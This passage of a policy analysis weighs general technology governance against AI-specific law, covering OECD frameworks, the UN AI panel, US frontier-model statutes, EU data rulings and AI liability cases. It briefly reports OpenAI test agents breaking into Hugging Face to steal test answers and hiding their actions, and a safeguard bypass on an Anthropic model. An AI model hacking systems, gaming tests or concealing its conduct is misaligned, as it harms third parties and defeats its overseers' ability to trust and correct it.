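The OECD has since applied the framework to synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. In *Anticipatory Governance for Responsible Innovation in Synthetic Biology* (May 2026), Sarliève and García used the five elements to sort what member countries were doing. They found activity under every element, including ethics advisory bodies, foresight exercises and pilot schemes. Because they organised their search by those elements, their findings are little evidence that the framework caused any of this activity.

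The OECD paper finds that many countries announce principles in a national strategy without fully building them into policy. Governments often consult the public only occasionally, and gaps and overlaps remain between regulators when a technology crosses sectors. The paper concludes that governments mostly have the instruments they need, and that the harder task is making those instruments work together.

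The OECD takes a similar view of AI. It expects quantum computing, whose risks are still speculative, to need different treatment from fields that already have rules. It says governance in health, biosafety and AI may be "more a question of filling gaps or coordination". So the OECD does not offer the framework as a replacement for AI rules.

The framework has also led to more specific instruments. The synthetic biology paper is groundwork for an OECD recommendation on emerging biotechnologies, expected by the end of 2026. A neurotechnology toolkit uses the five elements to help governments carry out an earlier recommendation on that field. The OECD and the World Health Organization have produced a tool for assessing new health technologies, which the ministry in the example could use.

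The record on foresight is less encouraging. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and finds that early signals are difficult to interpret. Generative AI reached the public midway through that period, and the OECD concedes in the framework itself that it took many people by surprise.

### Committees to coordinate the regulators

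Marchant and Wallach also think that existing agencies cannot manage new technologies alone. Most of the agencies' statutes cover health and the environment, but people also worry about privacy, fairness and human enhancement. A single agency and a small group of companies could handle most questions about asbestos at work, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. Slower regulation has also made the pacing problem worse.

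Marchant and Wallach cite American nanotechnology policy in the 2000s as a cautionary example. Federal agencies, university centres, campaign groups and standards bodies worked separately on the same issues and produced more than a dozen significant codes and voluntary schemes. The International Council on Nanotechnology came closest to coordinating this work, maintaining a database of research on risks and a guide to good practice. Some campaign groups were reluctant to join because its main income was a $50,000 annual fee from industry members, and it has since closed.

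In *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Wallach and Marchant (2013) proposed a coordinating committee to act as an "issue manager". The committee would keep track of existing rules, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring companies, critics and officials together, but it could not make rules itself. It would try codes and standards first, and go to the legislature only if those could not work. A committee on drones, for example, might have warned that the aviation regulator was not going to deal with privacy.

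Marchant and Wallach's proposal would give AI its own body within a common scheme. Each technology would have a separate committee, and the committees would share information through a council. In 2015 they suggested AI as a pilot, because opinions about it had not yet hardened and no agency was responsible for its risks. They did not settle where a committee would get its authority or its funding, and they considered funding the hardest question. Marchant now expects no single best answer. In *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), he recommends combining several imperfect tools and trying to make up for the flaws of each.

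More than ten years after the pilot proposal, Bailey (2026) wrote in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on them and no institution built for either job. In its March 2026 AI policy framework, the White House preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). The case for a coordinator is therefore at least as good as it was in 2015. But a committee starting now would find companies, states and campaigners already committed to their positions.

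### Adaptive regulation

A committee can find a gap, but someone still has to write a rule to fill it while knowing very little. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) takes up the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's description of regulation as itself a technology, with its own benefits and risks. Besides the early ignorance behind the Collingridge dilemma and the constant change behind the pacing problem, the paper identifies two more difficulties. A technology may have a small chance of causing extreme harm or benefit, and people react to rules by evading them or turning against them.

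The paper proposes adaptive regulation as the default, meaning that a regulator plans from the start to collect evidence about a rule and revise it. For health chatbots, a regulator might set a maximum error rate on a standard list of questions, require companies to report injuries, and tighten or relax the limit after two years. This approach suits mistakes that are common and fairly small. It works poorly for catastrophes, because the first good evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The paper therefore treats extreme risks separately, and recommends specifying them early and using scenarios to plan for them. Where companies are likely to evade a rule, it recommends preparing to cope with the harm as well as trying to prevent it.

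If Dickinson is right about how long American agencies take to issue a rule, few agencies could revise a rule every two years. Adaptive regulation also gives little reason to prefer either a general framework or AI law, since a legislature can put a review date in an AI statute as easily as in any other.

### The same choice at the United Nations

In 2023 several public figures, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for a global AI agency. Altman wanted one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear activities. Ryan Nabil argued in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should update its existing bodies instead.

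Nabil, who works at a Washington think tank, thought the nuclear comparison was misleading. Nuclear power needs special materials and often secret knowledge, and a handful of states dominate it. AI depends more on data and algorithms, which are easier to obtain, and private companies lead the field. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad, but they do not agree about the long-term risks of AI. In 2023, India, Russia and three other countries voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China, Israel, Turkey and five others abstained.

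He also argued that AI poses different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons belong to arms control, facial recognition to human rights, and poor countries' access to AI to development. He wanted UN agencies to build up expertise in their own fields, the International Telecommunication Union to do more on technical standards, and the UN to advise governments that lacked specialists. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) likewise thought strengthening the weak network of existing institutions was the most realistic course.

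The UN has taken a middle course. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, companies and civil society. Both cover only AI, and neither can regulate it. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Days later about 1,500 delegates attended the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to China's *National Business Daily* (2026). The next will be in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua (Wang and Chen 2026). The UN has not created the agency that Nabil opposed, and it still has an envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose brief covers digital and emerging technologies in general.

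In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had announced its assessment of the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which a body covering all technologies might have found difficult to do. The panel first blamed poor cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, were useful but might not be enough for more capable agents. Lu's view supports part of the case for common lessons, but also suggests that AI will need measures of its own.

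Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI, which draws on those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, leaves out the people who build the systems. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel must be useful to governments without losing its scientific independence.

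### Procedures without duties

The main objection to general frameworks is that they tell governments how to deliberate but impose no duties on anyone. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who similarly argued in 2019 that vague principles and company codes on AI ethics gave policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation". Science|Business found the OECD framework "rather high-level and abstract", and reported that the OECD's 2019 guidelines on neurotechnology had led mostly to more guidelines and very few laws.

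Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, replies that critics expect rules too soon, because foresight can first help a government decide where to spend money and build expertise. Waiting to regulate is reasonable for a technology still in the laboratory, but less so for chatbots that people already ask about their medicines.

A better reply is that soft law sometimes becomes binding. Perset and colleagues report that the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States, among others, have used the OECD's definition of an AI system in laws, regulations or guidance. Investors and markets can also enforce standards. In 2023 Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to show that they managed risks in line with OECD standards. Gold exchanges in Istanbul and India and trading bodies in London and Dubai require traders to follow the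 OECD's standards on responsible business.

However, the definition comes from the OECD's principles for AI, and the gold trade has its own guidance on minerals, so neither success came from a general framework for emerging technologies. The gold standards also work because dealers need access to those markets. A company can put a health chatbot online without joining any exchange, so it could ignore similar standards unless its investors, the app stores or a legislature insisted on them.

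## The case for rules written for AI

Supporters of an AI-specific regime want legislatures to put some duties on AI developers simply because they develop AI. They think AI is new in ways that matter to law, so general rules will miss some of its harms and reach others too late.

### Lessig's answer to the law of the horse

The best-known reply to Easterbrook came from Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). Lessig compared a shop that sells pornography with a website that sells it. The shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website in the 1990s had no easy way of telling. A law against selling pornography to children applied equally to both sellers, but it worked much better in the shop.

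Lessig argued that law is only one of the things that govern behaviour, along with social norms, prices and the physical layout of the world. On a computer network, the equivalent of this layout is code, which people write and can rewrite. A government that wants its rule to work online may therefore have to regulate the code, perhaps by requiring browsers to signal when the user is a child.

Similarly, how readily a chatbot tells people to stop taking their medicine depends partly on how its developer trained it, so a rule about training or testing might do more good than a rule about advice. But Lessig did not ask for a separate body of law for each technology, and he worried that governments would hide their rules in code, where citizens might not notice them. His reply gives lawmakers good reason to learn how AI works, but less reason to pass an AI statute.

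Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that Easterbrook's view suited the simpler systems of 1996. They think AI needs technology-specific rules because it is opaque, acts with some independence and can cause failures across whole institutions. They sort its risks into three kinds: functional risks, such as biased outputs; structural risks, such as job losses and disinformation; and relational risks, which arise when companies know far more than their users or regulators.

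Much of that list is older than AI. Governments were dealing with monopolies and disinformation long before computers, and one of the article's examples, a McDonald's tool that could not understand orders, does little to justify a new branch of law. Currie and colleagues also recommend before-the-fact rules, even though they argue that conventional rules of this kind work less and less well because AI changes after release. These positions are compatible only if regulators keep checking systems after release, as Currie and colleagues propose.

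### What is different about AI

The more specific arguments concern features of AI that cause problems for particular legal rules. One such feature is that AI models acquire abilities nobody planned. A developer typically trains a language model to predict missing words in a vast amount of text. Wang and colleagues explain that the model builds an internal representation of the text, which lets it do many tasks it wasn't trained to do. Negligence law generally holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and a developer may be able to say truthfully that it did not foresee what its model would do.

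Drug companies are in much the same position with side effects, and governments require trials before a drug goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. So AI is not unique in this respect, but the comparison hardly favours general law, since those requirements come from laws written for medicines.

The second feature is that thousands of products can use the same model. Suppose the health chatbot's maker bought access to another company's model and adjusted it with medical texts. American product liability law makes the supplier of a part liable if the part itself was defective, if putting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in putting it there. A court can apply this rule to a tyre, because a tyre is still recognisable once it is on a car. Wang and colleagues point out that adjusting an AI model changes the model itself, so a court may struggle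 to say which company caused the fault. Courts could hold every company in the chain liable and let them argue about who pays, but working out the shares would be slow and expensive. A judgment against one chatbot company also would not fix the other products built on the same model.

Opacity makes this worse, because even the developer may not be able to explain why the model gave a particular answer. But courts have long inferred people's intentions from their actions, without being able to see inside their minds. The more serious difficulty is that developers hold most of the evidence. Currie and colleagues suggest "transparency escrows", in which companies deposit confidential data that regulators can review. A legislature could require such deposits from any industry, though it would have to decide what an AI company should deposit.

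Autonomy causes a different problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, acting on other computers or services with little human direction. An agent may do something that would be a crime for a person without anyone having intended it. American state laws on frontier models already describe such acts as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

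### Risk before anything is sold

Product law mostly applies once a company offers something to the public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that this is too late for AI. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been cleared for public release, and both were trying to steal the answers to a test.

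Toner thinks regulators should stop treating AI companies as software vendors and look to industries where the work itself is dangerous, such as chemical plants, large banks and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. As a modest first step, she would have companies take the safety tests they already run before releasing a model and run them regularly on their best internal models, perhaps every three months. Later, governments could place "resident examiners" in AI companies, like those who work inside major American banks, and require the companies to report incidents.

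General law does address dangers that escape from private premises. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless. Hugging Face might well have a claim against OpenAI under more modern rules. But such a claim helps only after the harm is done, and the victim has to know where the harm came from. Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in.

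Toner's comparisons support special rules for dangerous industries, but not necessarily rules written for AI. A government could require any company to report dangerous internal experiments. But it would then have to define "dangerous" for every industry at once, and governments have regulated pathogens, banks and chemical plants separately.

### One law for all AI, or special rules for the largest models

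People who want AI-specific rules disagree about how much those rules should cover. Some want one law for all AI. The leading example is the EU's AI Act, which puts its strictest duties on the uses it classes as riskiest. A bill in the UK House of Lords, which Currie and colleagues describe, would create an AI Authority and require businesses to make someone responsible for AI compliance. Others want special rules only for frontier models and would leave other AI to general law.

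The wide form makes most sense for AI that does one job, such as scoring applicants for jobs, credit or flats. Wang and colleagues note that these systems raise much the same concerns about fairness and accountability in every sector, so one set of principles can cover them. General-purpose models don't fit this pattern. A bill in New Mexico would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. Lenders can list these for a credit score, but nobody can usefully list them for a poem written by a chatbot.

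However, the wide form is also easiest to replace with a technology-neutral rule in the areas where it works best. A legislature worried about unfair rejections could give every applicant a right to an explanation, whether a neural network, a spreadsheet or an official made the decision. Supporters of a single AI law need to show that AI creates a problem such a rule would miss, for instance that one flawed system can repeat the same mistake across a whole industry.

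The narrow form rests on the risk of catastrophe. It has to justify a technical trigger, since there is no particular use to regulate, and Wang and colleagues, who are generally against such triggers, say when they would accept one:

1. A technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology or the way someone has configured it.
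3. The benefits of the technology-specific rule outweigh the harm it does.

They give nuclear power as an example where neutral rules are inadequate, because contamination is too severe and lasting to deal with afterwards. They also cite fake sexual images of real people. The law can punish whoever makes one, but the harm is immediate and people can make the images cheaply in large numbers. A legislature might therefore require image generators to include filters that block them. People can often get around today's filters, so the rule would depend on better ones.

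The health chatbot fails the test's first condition, because it is practical to require anyone who sells a medical advice product to test it. Help with making a biological weapon is more likely to pass, because compensation after an epidemic would be worth little and the developer might go bankrupt long before paying its share.

The word "demonstrably" is hard to apply to a disaster that has never happened, because the clearest demonstration that general law is inadequate would be the disaster itself. A legislature applying this test has to accept arguments like the one about a bankrupt company, or it will never act in time. Whether a rule meets the third condition also depends on what it requires. A duty to publish a safety plan costs a large company very little, so modest benefits would justify it, whereas a licence would need much stronger evidence.

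### What the American measures require

Three American states have enacted the narrow form. California was first, with SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. New York signed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in early 2026 to resemble California's law. Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three laws use the same core template.

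The laws apply to developers of frontier models and set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), which counts the computation used to train a model and to adjust it later. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. These developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from their internal use of models.

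| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Enacted September 2025 | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
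| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) gives the incident deadline and describes the new office. The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the starting date, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the fines in New York and California.

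All three laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Bad medical advice is not on the list, however many people it injures, so these laws would not help the man who had the stroke.

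The quarterly reports on internal use partly address Toner's complaint that policymakers have ignored what happens inside the companies. But Toner says that no existing policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Hugging Face break-in.

These laws require much less of companies than their subject might suggest. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, so a company can choose to make few commitments. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, the auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the Act's duties, which include following its own framework, and nobody has to certify that the model is safe.

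The fines are small too. For a company with exactly $500 million in revenue, the highest fine for a repeat violation in Illinois is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, while EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue. Injured people can't sue under the Illinois Act, but they keep all their rights under other law.

The federal measures are looser still. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides, through a classified process, how capable of cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory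 licence. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

In practice the government has been more forceful. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that, within days of the order, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, and the government lifted the controls two weeks later. So although the voluntary scheme was written for AI, the government compelled Anthropic through export controls, which cover many other technologies.

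On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, though a Free Press Journal headline calls it "morally binding" (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

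The Accord may not stay voluntary, since the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine.

### The capture objection

Dickinson fears AI rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and Teachout fears special laws that exempt those companies from stricter laws. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, shares Dickinson's fear. Kahn and Forlini quote him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

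The state laws on frontier models don't fit Sacks's theory well. Most of the duties don't apply to a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, even if it has raised billions from investors. In Illinois, the large developers also pay for running the scheme. California's legislature wrote in the law that it did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier.

Illinois provides more support for Teachout's fear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could therefore cause such harms through carelessness and owe nothing. The Act that the governor signed in July, which has a similar name, preserves existing remedies.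 Both bills were written for AI, but they would have had opposite effects on people with a claim. A voter who worries about capture would do well to read an AI bill's liability clauses before its safety clauses.

### Two systems on the border

The objection that nobody can define AI is easier to assess with real systems than with light switches. Google trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, to fill in missing words, much as developers train modern chatbots. Programmers have adapted it to many tasks, but it does not write fluent text. Wang and colleagues use it to show how hard their own definition of general-purpose AI is to apply.

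How BERT is classified matters under a broad law, because a company that uses it to sort job applications needs to know which duties it has. The classification hardly matters under the state laws on frontier models. A lawyer could argue about whether BERT was "designed for generality of output", as California's definition requires, but its training used a tiny fraction of the 10^26 operations that those laws set as their threshold.

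Some climate models need enormous amounts of computation, and Wang and colleagues warn that a compute threshold could cover them even though they are harmless. That is true of a rule that counts only computation, but California's law covers a model only if its developer also trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A climate model doesn't meet at least the last two conditions. The objection is therefore serious for a single law covering all AI, but much less so for special rules on frontier models.

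A precise threshold goes out of date. Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computation, and the rules would not cover a dangerous model below the threshold. To keep up, California will have its Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

The federal approach avoids this by measuring what a model can do, but the benchmark is classified. A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check the answer. In September, campaigners asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

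### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement between the three positions is about values, such as how much risk people should accept for the sake of new products. A good deal of it is about facts that somebody can check:

- Does old law reach the harms that AI causes? If courts and existing agencies have compensated people and made companies change their products, a new statute has less to do. Claims that fail because nobody can trace a fault through a chain of AI companies would count on the other side.
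- Do AI laws keep up with AI? Dickinson expects them to harden around the technology of the day. A law that its drafters could adjust when AI changed, without starting again, would be evidence against him.
- What have bodies and rules for a single technology achieved? Governments have already tried them for genome editing and, more recently, for neurotechnology. If they prevented harm or settled disputes that general law could not, AI might benefit from something similar.
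- Can general rules handle AI agents and dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve legitimate purposes and can also cause serious harm? Many criminal laws depend on what a person intended, and older controls on dangerous technology often depend on somebody handing over a physical object. An agent can break into a computer without anybody having intended it, and a model can give dangerous instructions without anything leaving the building.

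## What happened when existing laws were applied to AI

There is already a good deal of evidence on whether existing laws cover the harms AI causes. Courts and regulators in Europe and the United States have applied laws on privacy, faulty products, discrimination, medical devices, advertising and government purchasing to AI, and Britain's official policy is to rely on existing regulators.

### Credit scores and automated decisions

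The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, never mentions artificial intelligence. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan, if those decisions are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for instance where the person consents or a national law authorises the decision.

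The rule is easy to apply when one organisation both runs the computer and makes the decision, but lending often involves two. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could hardly explain a score it had not calculated, so under SCHUFA's interpretation nobody owed the applicant a proper explanation.

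The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle, if clients such as banks give the score a determining role in granting credit. The privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the agency and the lender must therefore comply. The Court left it to a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

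In a second case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually used, so that she could understand which of her data had counted and how. It could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

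The EU did not have to amend its laws. The rulings also cover traditional statistics as well as machine learning, so nobody had to decide whether SCHUFA's formula was AI. But the rulings came slowly. EU law had contained a similar right since 1995, but SCHUFA was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In the Austrian case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, the national court sent its question in February 2022 and waited three years for an answer.

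The kind of explanation the Court suggested also works better for some systems than others. With a credit model that has a list of inputs, a lender can show that two fewer late payments would have changed the outcome. A language model that reads two years of bank statements has no such list, and a small change in wording might change its answer for reasons no one could explain to the customer.

Parliament can also take such a right away. Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but in 2025 it loosened the rule to let companies make more decisions automatically if they provided safeguards.

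### Chatbots and product liability

Product liability can let a victim win without proving carelessness, but American courts had hesitated to apply it to software because software is not a physical object and can look more like a service or a publication.

Megan Garcia tested existing law in a case against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her son began using it soon after he turned fourteen, and later killed himself. She alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users and passed itself off as a real person, and even a lover. The company replied that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

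In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go ahead. The order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treats the app as a product where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The parties then settled on confidential terms, so no appeal court has reviewed the distinction.

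That distinction could be a problem for the man who had the stroke, because his complaint is about what the chatbot told him. In 1991 a US appeals court held that people poisoned by wild mushrooms could not bring a product liability claim over the contents of the guidebook they had used. To avoid the same result, the man would have to argue that the app's design was defective, perhaps because the app answered questions about stopping medicines without any safeguard. Almost any bad answer from a chatbot can be described as either bad content or a design defect.

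Other plaintiffs are making similar arguments. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. Eric Goldman, a law professor and frequent critic of such lawsuits, suggested in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, but he also thought it possible that plaintiffs' lawyers would destroy the AI industry. Neither has happened so far, and only a trial verdict or an appeal will show how much the Florida ruling helps plaintiffs.

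The European Union dealt with the same uncertainty by legislating. Its 1985 Product Liability Directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disputed whether software counted. A replacement adopted in 2024 expressly covers software, including AI, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the product, for example through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim need only show that this is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

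These changes solve much of the problem of proof. They would help a European in the position of the man with the stroke, but he might still not get past the first question. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that injured a reader by advising people to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The Court held that wrong health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive says that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information, like the column's advice, or a product defect, like a fault in a thermometer.

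The new directive is a general law about products. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a law specific to AI, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, by letting courts presume in some cases that the carelessness had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal mainly affects people whose harm the product rules don't cover. For example, someone who loses a job offer because of a badly run AI system has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, and must rely on national law without the easier rules of proof.

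### Hiring software and Colorado's law on AI

US federal law forbids hiring discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. An employer can break it unintentionally if a practice shuts out one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The main statutes apply to employers and their agents, but drafters in the 1960s were thinking of recruiters and employment agencies, not software companies.

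Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every company turned him down, often within minutes (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied the software.

In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims. It reasoned that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The court wrote, in a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

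One difficulty is that an agent normally acts under someone's control, and an employer cannot see how Workday's software reaches its scores. Chang answers that people often hire agents whose professional judgement they can't direct. The employer can still switch the software off, change its settings, overrule it or end the contract. The argument is persuasive when applied to a company that designs and sells screening tools. It would be harder to apply if a recruiter pasted two hundred CVs into a general chatbot and asked for the best ten, since the developer might not know the chatbot was being used for hiring. The employer would remain liable, but the applicants might have no claim against the developer.

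The case has also continued through a change of government. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Workday argued that the age claims rested on an agency's interpretation that courts no longer need to follow. The court disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to allow an immediate appeal on the point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The case supports Teachout's argument that private plaintiffs keep enforcing a law when federal officials lose interest.

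Mobley still has to prove his case, and evidence is a problem. In May 2025 the court let other people over forty join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. To qualify, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to Workday, there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Employers choose whether to turn the features on, and rejected applicants have no way of knowing whether theirs did. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

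Those are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both sides in March 2027. The plaintiffs have also failed to obtain the most obvious evidence, the results of Workday's own tests of its software for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results because the company's lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Under that ruling, a company can test for discrimination, as a careful company should, without showing the results to the people it may have harmed.

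Colorado tried to deal with such problems in advance with a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems, which required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. AEI called it a "gaudy, complex, technology-specific effort" to do what a plain ban on discrimination does better. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined the lawsuit, arguing that the duty to prevent unintentional disparities violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Later that month a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

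On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, admitted that the first law had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. It covers any technology that uses computation on personal data to help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care, rather than AI specifically. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's part in it within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

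The new law creates no new right to sue. It only determines how a court should divide the blame between a system's developer and its user when someone sues under existing discrimination law. The attorney general enforces the rest, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least a year to comply, because a promise to pursue only "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind the attorney general.

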